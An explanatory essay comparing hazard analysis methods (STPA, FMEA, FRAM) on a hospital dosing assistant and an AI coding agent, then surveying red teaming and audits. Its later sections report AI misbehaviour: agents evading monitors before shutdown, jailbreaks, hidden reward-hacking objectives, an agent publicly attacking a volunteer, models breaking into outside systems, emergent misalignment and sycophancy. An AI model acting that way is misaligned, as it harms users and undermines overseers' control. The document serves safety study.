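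The pharmacy managers are at the top of the hospital's diagram. They decide how pharmacists should check proposals and how many work each shift. The pharmacists are below them and receive proposals from the assistant. When a pharmacist approves a dose, the order goes to a nurse, who gives the drug to the patient. Pharmacists get information from the proposal and the patient's record, and managers get a monthly count of corrections. The diagram already shows a gap. No arrow runs from the bedside back to the pharmacist, so a pharmacist who approves a dangerous dose will usually not find out.

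### Four ways for an approval to be unsafe

In the third step, analysts consider how each control action could lead to a hazard. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four types of unsafe control action. For the pharmacist's approval, they might look like this:

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given when needed | The pharmacist doesn't approve a correct dose of an antibiotic, and a patient with a severe infection goes without it. |
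| Given when unsafe | The pharmacist approves a dose that is dangerous for this patient. |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The pharmacist approves a dose before the patient's latest kidney results arrive. |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | An approval for repeat doses stays in force after the patient's kidneys begin to fail. |

The last type applies only to actions that have a duration. Approval of a single dose has none, but a standing approval does.

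Every entry must include a context, because approving a dose isn't unsafe in itself. It must also lead to at least one hazard on the team's list. The first row doesn't, because a missing antibiotic is not a dose outside the safe range, at least not in the sense the team meant. Leveson and Thomas treat such a mismatch as a sign that a hazard may be missing, so the team would add a second hazard, that a patient doesn't receive a necessary drug in time. The English FMEA teams overlooked this kind of omission.

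Leveson and Thomas describe the four types as "provably complete". That may be true of the ways an action can go wrong, but not of the contexts, which the analysts have to supply. The kidney results are in the table only because somebody knew that kidney function affects the safe dose of some drugs.

### Why would a pharmacist approve a dangerous dose?

The final step is to construct loss scenarios, which explain how an unsafe control action could happen or how a hazard could arise without one. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2024) illustrates this with the crash of the Mars Polar Lander. The unsafe control action was that the spacecraft's computer turned off the descent engines too early, while the craft was still in the air. The legs had vibrated when they unfolded, and sensors in the feet sent a brief signal. Because of this misleading feedback, the computer registered a landing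 that had not happened. The vibration was within the design limits, and the software followed its specification.

Thomas sorts scenarios into four classes, according to where in the loop the trouble starts. For a dangerous dose, they could be:

1. The record correctly shows the danger, but the pharmacist approves the dose anyway.
2. The record is misleading, for example because it contains the wrong weight.
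3. The pharmacist withholds approval, but the software releases the proposal when a time limit expires.
4. No approval reaches the ward, but the nurse gives the dose because an old order is still on the chart.

The hospital's fault tree included the wrong weight but not the time limit or the old order, because it started from the pharmacist missing a dangerous dose. In the time limit and old order scenarios, the pharmacist notices the dose.

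The fading attention belongs to the first class. Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to consider, among other causes, decision-making that becomes inadequate over time. The team therefore has to ask what might change how pharmacists check, and what would alert them to the change.

Following the feedback loop shows why pharmacists come to trust the assistant more and check it less. If 1 in 2,000 proposals is dangerous, a pharmacist who reviews 100 a day will meet one about every 20 working days. All the other proposals strengthen the pharmacist's trust. Catching a dangerous one would weaken it, but a dangerous one that the pharmacist misses looks the same as a correct one. Nothing comes back from the ward to correct that impression. In the earlier calculation, nine out of ten patients who received such a dose came to no harm, and staff might blame the illness for the harm to the tenth.

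The managers' feedback is misleading too. At first, the pharmacists correct 49 of the year's 50 dangerous proposals. Once they miss 1 in 5, they correct 40. A manager who sees corrections fall could reasonably conclude that the assistant is getting better.

No part has failed in the usual sense. The assistant makes as many mistakes as before, the records are accurate, and the pharmacists approve or correct every proposal as the rules require. But the system lacks feedback about the errors the pharmacists miss. The monthly tests with deliberate errors would provide it if pharmacists and managers saw the results.

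STPA doesn't guarantee this result, because an analyst could attribute the approval to carelessness and move on to the next row. But the procedure does direct attention to the right place, and people who apply it to similar systems look for similar causes. For example, *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* lists incomplete feedback and automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions) among the possible reasons for unsafe decisions.

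### Three methods applied to a coding agent

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) studied an AI agent that writes code inside the company that developed it. They examined how staff might lose the ability to constrain, audit, reverse or stop the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm. Earlier STPA work in this area had focused on the loss of intellectual property. The researchers decided against a probabilistic model because there is no established way to break such an event into steps and no past catastrophe from which to calculate a rate.

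The researchers studied a generic company and reconstructed its controls from legislation, research and documents published by developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI. They assumed that it already monitored its agents, had people review code and ran at least some agents in restricted environments. Then they applied three methods.

System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) checks a plan for controlling a system before the details exist. Analysts look for incomplete feedback loops, unassigned responsibilities and poor coordination. AI developers don't publish a single plan of this kind, so Carlucci and colleagues compiled one from public sources. They identified 21 control relationships and about 50 gaps or inconsistencies. For example, the sources name an executive who can allow temporary use of a model before a full audit, but nobody who is responsible for pausing or restricting a model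 that staff no longer trust. Carlucci and colleagues do not claim that nobody has this job in practice, and companies may have assigned it without saying so publicly.

For the STPA, the researchers drew three controllers: the safety and security team, the software engineer and the agent itself. They identified eight hazards and about 250 loss scenarios, and condensed the scenarios into a few dozen types. In one unsafe control action, the safety team shuts down the agent only after it has produced something harmful. The team may have waited for permission, or the warning may have been stuck in a queue. In another type of scenario, someone stops scrutinising the agent's work because it has been good in the past, which is the same problem the pharmacists had.

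The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) is for systems in which every control works but ordinary variation adds up to something dangerous. Analysts describe the system as a set of linked activities and ask what happens when several of them are at the less careful end of normal. The study found four patterns:

- Staff grant exceptions, remove monitoring rules that never catch anything and leave review requirements unchanged as the agent produces more code. Each decision is reasonable, but together they weaken all the controls at once.
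- The company switches to a new model overnight, while its monitoring is still calibrated for the old one.
- The agent's code and tests gradually become the standard against which reviewers judge its later work.
- Reviewers read the agent's explanation alongside its code, and end up confirming the explanation when they should be examining the code independently.

The researchers also discarded two patterns, one because the assumed safeguards made it unrealistic and the other because it was ordinary software quality management. They note that FRAM works best when analysts can watch people at work, but here they had only documents. They also note that FRAM assumes everyone is doing their best, so it isn't suited to an agent that deliberately evades its monitors.

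Carlucci and colleagues conclude that tests of the model alone would have missed the findings from all three methods. This is convincing for the unassigned power to pause, the slow shutdown and the reviewers' habits, because these are features of the company, not the model. It is less convincing as a claim about all the STPA results. Developers could test a model for one of the unsafe control actions, writing code with security vulnerabilities, and for one type of scenario, in which the agent takes evasive action just before a shutdown. The study also included no model tests for comparison, and without internal data the researchers couldn't confirm that any of the problems occur. A developer could use the results as a list of things to check.

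### Khlaaf's operational envelope

Analysts can't list all the uses of a general-purpose AI model the way they can list the steps in a hospital pharmacy. Khlaaf (2023) argues in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that this makes it intractable to assess such a model's risks in general. Khlaaf proposes first defining an operational envelope, the conditions in which the system is supposed to work. The idea comes from automated driving, where engineers may design a car for motorways in clear weather without claiming that it works on city streets or in snow. Aviation regulators similarly certify a particular aircraft design, not vehicles in general.

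The envelope has five categories:

- the application, such as health care or finance
- the people involved, including users and those who label training data
- the vector, or route by which harm could arise, such as the data or the interface
- protected characteristics, such as race or disability
- assets, such as data or money

Assessors carry out a separate analysis for each intended use. They go through every category and consider how the categories interact, even where they see no risk. In one of Khlaaf's examples, the combination of health care, training data and race points assessors to a skin cancer classifier that misses tumours because its training images don't represent all skin tones properly. In another, workers suffer distress from labelling hateful material. Assessors who thought only about what a model tells its users would probably overlook this harm.

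Khlaaf considers FMEA a poor fit for AI. Engineers designed it for hardware, whose parts fail at random and at measurable rates, whereas software usually fails because of its design. Khlaaf's framework includes a score for likelihood and severity but leaves open how to estimate the likelihood for an AI system.

The envelope makes the search manageable by limiting which uses the analysis covers. If the hospital assesses its assistant for adults on general wards, the analysis won't cover a doctor who starts using it for newborns. Khlaaf would see this as a reason to have an envelope, because it lets the hospital recognise when the assistant is being used outside the conditions it assessed. But someone has to enforce those limits, and while a hospital can block the assistant on certain wards, the developer of a public chatbot has much less control over what people use it for.

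### Hazards outside the diagram

All these methods depend on a description of the system, so they can miss a hazard that involves something the analysts left out. Leveson and Thomas acknowledge that a control structure usually omits purely physical relationships, such as how close two components are or how a fire might spread. The hospital's diagram wouldn't show that two drugs in similar packaging sit next to each other on a shelf. HAZOP can have the same problem. *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* warns that one version of HAZOP may give incomplete or misleading results if the diagrams it relies on are inaccurate or incomplete.

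High coverage figures can hide the gap. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) reports an STPA in which a language model listed 156 unsafe control actions and linked each one to a hazard. The links were complete "by construction", because the software created a slot for each combination of controller, action and type. A controller missing from the diagram would have no slots, so leaving it out wouldn't lower the coverage figure.

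Defenders of STPA reply that the diagram is a draft. Analysts start with a few broad controllers, add detail and return to earlier steps when something doesn't fit. According to Leveson and Thomas, even a mistake about who controls whom rarely matters much, because an action mislabelled as feedback will come up again when the analysts look for faulty feedback. This is a good answer for mislabelled arrows but not for missing ones. Involving more people is a better remedy for those, since a nurse who helped to draw the hospital's diagram might well mention the shelf. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) asked participants to concentrate on mapping the system, then used their contributions in a full STPA.

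### Different analysts, different hazards

The two Sri Lankan teams worked in the same pharmacy and followed the same instructions, yet one divided dispensing into eight main steps and the other into five. They listed 48 and 42 failure modes, and each team found some that the other didn't. *Applying systems-theoretic process analysis in the context of cooperative driving* (2019) praises STPA but reports that its completeness depends on the participants' expertise and imagination, a criticism made of other methods too. Results also vary when language models replace people. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* found that thoroughness varied by more than a factor of three among models from five vendors that performed STPA on the same kinds of hardware.

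Carlucci and colleagues accept that other analysts would plausibly have drawn different diagrams and found different hazards. They consider this normal for qualitative methods, which still rely on judgement but make it open to inspection. This openness is an advantage over an unstructured discussion because a reviewer can see which controllers the analysts included and which questions they marked as not applicable.

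More detailed rules may also reduce the variation. Thomas says the four classes of scenario make results more consistent and less dependent on who does the analysis, though they take longer to teach. He developed the approach, and his slides give no measurements of agreement between analysts. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) also suggests that fixed steps for drawing the control structure improve repeatability, because they prompted the researchers to recheck details. The researchers didn't test this by having several analysts work independently.

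An organisation can also take advantage of the differences by having two teams work separately and then combining their lists. The combined list includes every hazard that either team found. The Sri Lankan teams exchanged the failure modes that only one team had listed, so that both could score them.

### Ranking a long list

A thorough search can find more hazards than anyone has time to deal with. FMEA teams usually rank them by multiplying scores for severity, probability and how hard the failure is to detect. Shebl and colleagues explain that the result is unreliable because the scores show only an order. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4 but not necessarily twice as bad, so the product of the scores has no clear meaning.

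Suppose two failures are equally hard to detect, and both score 8 for detection. A frequent minor failure might score 3 for severity and 8 for probability, while a rarer, serious one might score 8 for severity and 3 for probability. Multiplying the three scores gives 192 for both. If the team raises each severity score by one point, the minor failure's total rises to 256 and the serious one's rises only to 216. The teams' probability scores also had little relationship to how often staff reported the same failures.

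Leveson and Thomas propose ranking STPA results by the losses they lead to. This avoids doubtful probabilities, but it helps only when the losses differ. At the hospital, all four unsafe approvals could kill a patient.

Carlucci and colleagues did not rank their findings, arguing that likelihood estimates based on public documents would look more quantitative than they were. They left the ranking to developers with access to incident records. Before ranking the scenarios, a developer could look for measures that address many of them at once. They suggested slowing the agent down or holding back its output until the monitoring has caught up. This would help whether the delay came from a slow approval procedure, a late warning or too many alerts, so the developer wouldn't need to know which was most likely.

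### Systems that change after the analysis

A hazard analysis describes a system at one point in time, but AI developers may replace a model within months. The coding-agent study identified model replacement as a hazard in its own right, since monitoring designed for one model may not suit the next. The work is also slow. Each Sri Lankan team needed ten hours of meetings to analyse a process that involved no computers.

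Much of an STPA analysis still applies when the technology changes. The control structure shows what each controller does rather than how the technology works, and Leveson and Thomas recommend starting before engineers have made detailed design decisions. If the hospital's supplier released a more accurate assistant, pharmacists would still approve its proposals and still get no feedback on the errors they missed, so the team could keep its diagram and most of its scenarios.

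Changes in who controls what are more serious. If the new version could renew prescriptions without waiting for a pharmacist, it would become a controller with its own control actions, and the team would have to go through all four types for each one. Gradual changes are harder to notice because no release date marks them. For these, Carlucci and colleagues recommend regularly measuring, for example, how much code the agent submits compared with how much people can review, and how many exceptions to its restrictions are still in force.

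## Which methods find more when they are tried on the same system?

Researchers have compared hazard analysis methods by applying at least two of them to the same system, including reactor controls, a spacecraft, air traffic control and a few systems in cars and trains. STPA found more in most of these trials, usually because it identified problems with software, people or badly timed signals. But people who developed or taught STPA took part in several of the trials, and few of the trials tested the other methods on equal terms.

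### EPRI's study of digital reactor controls

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), whose members include electricity companies, published a large comparison of methods in 2013. Nuclear plants were replacing analogue controls with digital ones, and engineers at member companies had told EPRI that the traditional methods worked less well on digital equipment than they would like. Ray Torok, an EPRI project manager, gave this as the reason for the comparison at a hearing that year (transcript, NRC, *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems*, 2013).

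EPRI wanted to know how comprehensive, practical and cost-effective each method was. *Assessment of Hazard Analysis Methods for Nuclear Power Cyber Security* lists the methods as fault trees, two versions of FMEA, HAZOP, STPA and purpose graph analysis, which maps a plant's measurements to its states and its processes to its goals. Design FMEA starts with the failure of a single component and works upward, while functional FMEA starts with what a whole system is supposed to do.

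The analysts worked on a real reactor design. A plant of that design had once had an accident they didn't know about, and STPA was the only method that led them to a scenario for it. The result is impressive, but the account comes from an introductory guide to STPA by Leveson and others. Teikari (2014) repeats it in *Hazard analysis methods of digital I&C systems*, a review for VTT, Finland's technical research centre.

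One accident also can't rank the methods. Suppose six methods each have a 20% chance of finding a particular accident scenario, independently of one another. The chance that exactly one of them finds it is

6 × 0.2 × 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.39

So about two times in five, a single method would be the only one to succeed even though all six were equally good.

It is also unclear how independent the study was. *Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC* (Thomas, Birla and colleagues, 2021) cites it as research independent of STPA's developers, but the 2013 transcript lists John Thomas, who later co-wrote the STPA handbook, among EPRI's representatives. His involvement doesn't discredit the result, but a method may do better in a trial simply because a leading expert helps with it.

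A year later, EPRI staff told the same committee that no single method, STPA included, was sufficient and that analysts had to combine several (Antonescu and Lai, 2015, *Certification of the Minutes of the Meeting of the ACRS Subcommittee*). The four main ones were event trees, both versions of FMEA, and STPA.

In an EPRI-funded assessment of the methods' use against cyberattacks, Turner and colleagues describe different gaps in each. FMEA and HAZOP examine failures one at a time, so they miss harmful combinations. Fault trees are good at finding combinations. One for a circulating water system revealed eight pairs of digital faults that could each disable the system without any hardware failure or human error. STPA is good for analyzing interactions between controllers, but it isn't meant to explain how a component might fail. It covers single failures only if the analysts consider each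 feedback signal in isolation, which defeats the method's purpose.

Torok told the committee that combining methods can also save work. Analysts who start from every component spend much of their time on failures that have no bearing on safety. He guessed that a 1,000-page FMEA might shrink to 100 pages if a top-down analysis first identified the parts that matter.

EPRI and Sandia National Laboratories later scored a range of methods against six criteria for analysing cyber threats, such as whether a method reveals failure modes unique to digital components. STPA and fault trees both scored well, but again no method met every need, so the researchers merged the two into a procedure called HAZCADS. Williams and Clark describe this work in *Addressing Cyber Hazards in Nuclear Power Plants with Systems Theoretic-Informed Fault Trees*. Criteria like these measure what a method can represent,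 not how often its users find real flaws.

### Adding STPA to an existing analysis

An easier way to compare methods is to apply STPA to a system that engineers have already analysed with an older method and see whether it finds anything new. Teikari describes three examples.

Researchers from MIT and Japan's space agency, including Leveson, applied STPA to an uncrewed craft that carries cargo to the International Space Station. They found every cause in the agency's fault tree and others that were not in it, such as late commands and late feedback.

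At the Darlington nuclear plant in Canada, engineers had already analysed a shutdown system with FMEA. Song, a master's student, applied STPA to the same system and found more hazards, failure modes and causes than the FMEA had, though Teikari notes that none of the additions was particularly significant.

The third example is NextGen, the American programme to move air traffic control from ground-based to satellite-based systems. The existing fault trees attributed communication errors to hardware or software failures, and treated human errors as random events with a probability. The STPA included the same communication errors, but also gave other causes for them and some guidance on why people make mistakes.

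Leveson and Thomas claim in their handbook that, in such evaluations, STPA found all the causes that the older methods found, and many more. The spacecraft study supports this. The Darlington study supports the claim that STPA finds many more causes, but it also shows that the extra findings may not matter much. EPRI's advice to keep using FMEA alongside STPA is hard to reconcile with the claim that STPA finds all the causes the older methods find. If STPA always found everything FMEA finds, FMEA would be redundant, except perhaps as a way to save work.

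STPA also benefits from being done second. A second team can build on what the first team learned about the system, and if its members have read the first team's list, they can easily cover everything on it. A more balanced comparison would also give STPA's results to a new FMEA team and count what that team adds.

Teikari considered the experience with STPA very positive so far, but wanted more experience from projects to which neither Leveson nor her students had contributed directly. He cautioned that STPA's ability to find everything that HAZOP and FMEA find was theoretical.

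### Exercises with a hidden flaw

Thomas ran seminars and workshops for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which wanted to know whether its staff could learn STPA. In the workshops, randomly assigned groups of two to eight staff applied the method to two real systems from the nuclear industry. Professional teams using standard methods had overlooked flaws in both systems, and the flaws had led to real events. The participants heard about these only after handing in their results. Thomas and colleagues report that every group found real flaws, and that groups of about four or more people gave the most consistent results.

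Hiding the flaws is a strength of this design because it prevents analysts from working backward from a known answer. But every group used STPA, so the random assignment decided only who worked with whom. Without a group that used FMEA or no formal method, nobody can tell how much of the success came from STPA and how much came from having a new group of engineers look for problems.

The choice of systems is a bigger problem. Suppose two methods each find 60 of 100 flaws, and that finding a flaw with one method doesn't change the chance that the other will find it. The second method then finds 60% of the 40 flaws that the first misses, which is 24. A researcher who tests both methods only on those 40 flaws will report a score of 24 to 0 for the second. Testing only on the flaws that the second method misses would favor the first by the same score.

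The NRC mainly wanted to know whether people with little training in STPA could use it to find flaws that professional reviews had missed. The exercises show that they can, at least when an expert is available to answer questions about the procedure.

### Controlled experiments

Experiments with volunteers let researchers change the method while keeping the system and the task the same. In the winter of 2014–15, 21 students at the University of Stuttgart applied fault trees, FMEA and STPA to a train's door control, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. They identified more software safety requirements with STPA, but it took them longer. Counting requirements probably also helped STPA, whose procedure turns each unsafe control action into a requirement, whereas FMEA produces a list of failures that the students then had to convert into requirements.

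Researchers applied STPA and FMEA to the same forward collision avoidance system for cars and got similar results from both, so STPA has not done better in every comparison.

*A controlled experiment on component fault trees* compared ordinary fault trees with a newer kind that follows the structure of the design. Each of 18 participants from industry and academia used both on aviation tasks. The number of correct solutions did not differ significantly, although the participants thought highly of the newer kind's modelling capabilities. With so few people, the experiment could have missed a modest difference. Still, the result is a reason not to treat opinions as evidence of performance, and much of the evidence from the NRC workshops consists of opinions, such as most participants' view that their part of the agency would benefit from STPA.

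### Does counting hazards measure anything useful?

The number of findings depends heavily on how finely the analysts divide them. The hospital team could write "the pharmacist approves a dangerous dose" once, or once for each of the 300 drugs in the pharmacy, which would make the list longer without adding a new idea.

Williams and Clark's ordinary fault tree for a small laboratory cooling system had seven basic events, and adding STPA's unsafe control actions brought the total to 30. Four of the additions concern the same wrong instruction, "open the valve", as it passes through four devices on the control network. The four devices are separate places to guard against hackers, but the four additions describe nearly the same way for the tank to drain.

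Counts of findings are even harder to compare when methods produce different kinds of result. In the coding-agent study by Carlucci and colleagues, STPA gave about 250 loss scenarios and FRAM gave four patterns, but this difference does not show that STPA is better. The study is the closest to a direct comparison on an AI system, but the researchers used the methods to complement one another, not to rank them.

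Differences between analysts can also be mistaken for differences between methods. The language models in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* all used STPA but varied widely in thoroughness, so a trial with only one team per method may mostly measure differences between the teams.

A better measure would be the share of known serious flaws that a team finds, along with the number of false or trivial warnings it produces. Without the second figure, a team could score perfectly by listing everything imaginable, even though nobody would have time to act on the list.

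### How could anyone know what the analysts missed?

To calculate the share of flaws that a team finds, researchers need to know about the flaws it missed. One way is to wait for those flaws to cause incidents. Shebl and colleagues did something similar when they compared two hospital teams' FMEAs with incident reports. Real incidents are convincing evidence, but serious ones are rare, and a flaw that hasn't yet caused harm won't appear in the records.

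Researchers can also plant as many flaws as they like in a design, and they know the right answers from the start. But they can plant only flaws they have thought of, so the test gives little evidence about kinds of failure that nobody has imagined.

The overlap between two independent teams gives a rough estimate of what both missed. Suppose each team lists 40 hazards and 20 appear on both lists. The second team has found half of the first team's hazards. If it also found half of all the hazards there are, the total must be about 80:

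40 × 40 / 20 = 80

Together the teams found 60 hazards, so about 20 remain. This estimate is reliable only if all hazards are about equally easy to find and the teams don't share blind spots. If both teams work from a diagram that leaves out a controller, their findings will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low. Teams using different methods might share fewer blind spots, which is a reason to run several methods even if none is clearly the best.

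### What counts as equal effort?

A team that works longer will usually find more, so a comparison has to account for total person-hours, not just meeting time. Teikari gives the minimum team as four people for FMEA or HAZOP and one for a fault tree or STPA. Ten hours of meetings would therefore take at least 40 person-hours with FMEA but could take as few as ten with STPA.

Training, however, counts against STPA. Teikari rates the expertise that STPA requires as high and that of FMEA and HAZOP as medium, and Thomas and colleagues mention an 80-hour STPA class that is much more extensive than their own workshops. A hospital that needs one analysis should include such a class in the total, but a reactor manufacturer that will use the method for twenty years can largely ignore it.

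### A fair test

A fair test would use systems that experts had approved before anyone discovered their serious flaws. Researchers would choose the systems without regard to which method had missed the flaws. They would then randomly assign several comparable teams to each method and give each team the same total hours and an equally skilled facilitator. Other teams would work the same hours without a formal method, to show how much the methods themselves contribute.

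The teams would not know about the flaws, and the judges would not know which method each team had used. An expert can recognise STPA from phrases such as "unsafe control action", so somebody would have to rewrite all the findings in the same plain language before the judges saw them.

None of the comparisons meets all these conditions:

| Comparison | Real flaw hidden from the analysts? | Other methods tried? | Main weakness |
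|---|---|---|---|
| EPRI's reactor study | Yes, one accident | Yes | A single accident can't rank the methods |
| NRC workshops | Yes, in two systems | No | The older methods had already missed the flaws |
| Spacecraft, Darlington and NextGen | No | Yes, in earlier analyses | The STPA came second |
| Stuttgart students | No | Yes | Requirements are not the same as real flaws |

EPRI's study comes closest to answering this question because it tested several methods against an accident that was hidden from the analysts. The NRC's study could have come even closer with two small changes. It already had hidden flaws, dozens of participants and randomly assigned groups, so the NRC only needed to have half of the groups use FMEA and to add some flaws that an earlier STPA had missed.

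Nobody has run the full test, probably partly because of its cost. Testing four methods, with five teams of four people for each, would take 80 skilled engineers. Language models could make the test much cheaper, since a researcher can run the same model twenty times with each method and give every run the same computing budget. But a model's training data may include accounts of a famous accident that reveal the flaw, so the researcher would need to use planted flaws or unpublished incidents. The result would show which method works best for that model, which may not be the one that works best for engineers.

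## What do red teaming and adversarial testing find that analysis on paper does not?

Red teaming and adversarial testing show how a system behaves when it runs. Engineers can work out much of an ordinary program's behaviour from its code, but an AI model learns its behaviour in training, which adjusts billions of numbers until the model's outputs score well. Developers have to run the model to find out what it will do. Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Assurance* that a system's behaviour also depends on the prompts, the documents it retrieves and the interactions between its components.

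The hospital's hazard analysis lists a dangerous proposal from the assistant as a possible cause of harm, but it doesn't identify which patients the assistant would make one for. If the assistant misreads records that give a child's weight in pounds, the fault won't appear in any design document, because no designer intended it. To find it, someone has to give the assistant such a record and check the dose it proposes.

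### Expert red teams

The organisers of a red-team exercise first decide which system to test, what access the testers get and which harms matter. The testers then use the system, form hunches about its weaknesses and change their approach after each response. When the system fails, they try to reproduce the failure, since a model can answer the same question differently each time. They then report it so that the developers can fix it and test again.

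At the hospital, a pharmacist and a nurse could spend a week testing a copy of the assistant on invented patients. The pharmacist might focus on drugs for which a small overdose is fatal. The nurse might paste in a muddled handover note of a kind no programmer would think to write.

Public contests do this on a much larger scale. In a November 2026 contest, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 AI models, according to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. They broke the models' safeguards 157,308 times, or in 2.8% of attempts. Only about a quarter of the participants succeeded at least once. The success rate ranged from 0.3% against the most resistant model to 11.4% against the least resistant.

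These figures help compare models, but they don't show how many different weaknesses the participants found, because thousands of breaks could come from variations on one trick. The organisers also have to define a break before they can count any, so the total covers only the harms they had in mind.

### Automated search guided by a score

A program can search for failures if a tester gives it a way to measure how close each attempt comes. The usual procedure is a loop:

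1. The tester defines a score that rises as the system gets closer to a particular harm.
2. The program generates a batch of inputs and runs the system on each one.
3. It keeps the inputs with the highest scores and alters them slightly.
4. It repeats the process until an input causes the harm or the budget runs out.

For the hospital's assistant, the score could be the proposed dose divided by the highest safe dose for that patient, so that anything above 1 is dangerous. The highest score in the first batch of invented records might be 0.9. Changing the kidney result in that record raises the score to 1.1, and adding a second drug that slows the body's removal of the first raises it to 1.6. The program finds this combination by keeping each change that raises the score, so no tester has to suspect it beforehand.

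In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, announced an automated technique for producing jailbreaks. According to AISI's summary, these jailbreaks are broadly effective against the best-defended systems. The technique searches for new ways to cause a type of failure that was already known.

### Agents that run open-ended audits

An auditing agent is an AI system that investigates another AI system. Anthropic adopted them because models now behave in more ways, and in more settings, than researchers can test by hand. In October 2025, the company released Petri, a free tool for running these audits.

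A researcher starts with a short instruction, such as "see what the assistant does when it can't find a test result it needs". The auditing agent invents a setting and plays the user. According to the overview *Petri*, the agent can also create imitation tools, change the target's instructions, and return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. A second model, the judge, reads the transcript and scores it for behaviours such as deception and sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with users too readily). Researchers then read the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

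Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and made it harder for models to recognise a test. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* that by May 2026 the company had used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. The nonprofit Meridian Labs took over the tool that month. Quantum Zeitgeist reports in *Petri 3.0 Adds Realism, Adaptability to AI Model Evaluations* that version 3.0 can also work with Bloom, which examines one behaviour in depth, whereas Petri covers many.

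### The study of real use

Testers can also learn from what a system has already done by searching its records and listening to the people it affects. That is how an incident in the matplotlib software project came to light, in which a volunteer rejected a code contribution from an autonomous AI agent and the agent published a personal attack to force the volunteer to reconsider. Anthropic cites the case as a real-world warning in its report on searching for similar behaviour in simulations.

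Large collections of records usually need to be filtered before anyone can read them. Anthropic filtered records of its own tests and training after finding that Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), but it missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that remained. This wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

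The fourth incident happened in January 2026, but nobody noticed it until August. Running a system creates evidence of its failures, but someone has to look for it.

At the hospital, the useful records might be of how long pharmacists take to approve each proposal. If the typical check shrinks from 40 seconds to five over six months, the pharmacists have probably stopped recalculating doses. The team could discover this without having predicted it, but only if someone plotted the times and thought the result was odd.

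### What the judge is able to notice

Every search needs a judge, whether a person, a model or a formula, to decide which results count as failures. If the judge checks for a harm the testers have already described, a longer search will produce more examples of that harm. A search can find a new kind of failure only if the judge can flag behaviour that passes all the existing checks.

Suppose the hospital's assistant adds the note "Checked against today's kidney result" to one of its proposals, but the record contains no kidney result from today. The dose happens to be safe and scores 0.8, so the automated search discards the case. A pharmacist who read the note would see a serious problem, because it describes a check that never took place and encourages colleagues to skip their own.

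Petri's judge would probably flag this too, because a false claim about a check falls under its deception heading. Broad headings like this let an automated judge catch failures nobody described in detail. But the judge can still miss a failure that fits none of its headings or looks harmless in the transcript.

Noticing the false note takes open-ended attention. Once someone has noticed it, the team can score the problem, for example by counting the claimed checks that have no matching entry in the record. An automated search can then use that score to measure the extent of the problem by finding the drugs and types of patient for which the assistant makes such claims.

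### Audits of models with planted behaviours

Researchers can test an audit by hiding something in a model and asking people to find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) did this at Anthropic in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to exploit the errors of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. For example, the model learned that these programs overrate recipes containing chocolate, so it added chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong. The researchers also trained it not to reveal this objective.

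Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three of them identified the objective. Those three could examine the model's internal workings and training data, while the fourth could only exchange messages with it. This is good evidence that an audit can uncover something the auditors were not told to look for. It is weaker evidence that the extra access helped, because only one team went without it and that team may have differed in other ways. The teams also knew they were taking part in an exercise, which gave them a reason to keep looking when the model seemed normal.

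A newer benchmark, *AuditBench* (2026), replaces the human teams with an AI agent and the single model with 56, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. The researchers gave the agent different tools and compared how often it identified the behaviour. It succeeded most often with tools that helped it question the model from outside, even though other tools could examine the model's internals. Some tools produced accurate clues that the agent failed to use well, so a tool can do well when tested alone and still add little to an audit.

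Anthropic tested its pre-release audits on models it had trained to sabotage the company openly. The audits can catch such a model, according to a January 2026 post on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*. A model that hid its intentions would be a harder test.

Researchers have already thought of the behaviours they plant, just as they have with planted design flaws. The best evidence about failures nobody had imagined comes from accidents.

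### The discovery of emergent misalignment

*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a failure that the researchers found by accident while studying whether models can describe their own learned habits. They had trained versions of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. When they asked the retrained models about other subjects, some of the answers were malicious, including recommendations of dangerous actions and claims that AI should enslave humans.

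On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the retrained GPT-4o gave such answers about 20% of the time, while the original never did. The researchers also trained a model on examples where the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a security class. That model did not become malicious in the same way, which suggests that the apparent intention behind the code mattered more than its flaws.

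Before publishing, the researchers mixed their real results with invented ones and asked other specialists to rate how surprising each would be. The specialists found the real results highly surprising. A hazard analysis of the training plan would therefore have been unlikely to include them, even if several of these specialists had taken part. It would have listed insecure code as a hazard, but probably not hostility towards humanity.

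The researchers found the problem by asking the model questions unrelated to its training and reading the answers. A scored search for security flaws would also have missed it, however long it ran.

### The April 2025 sycophancy release

People can also notice a problem without recognising how serious it is. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

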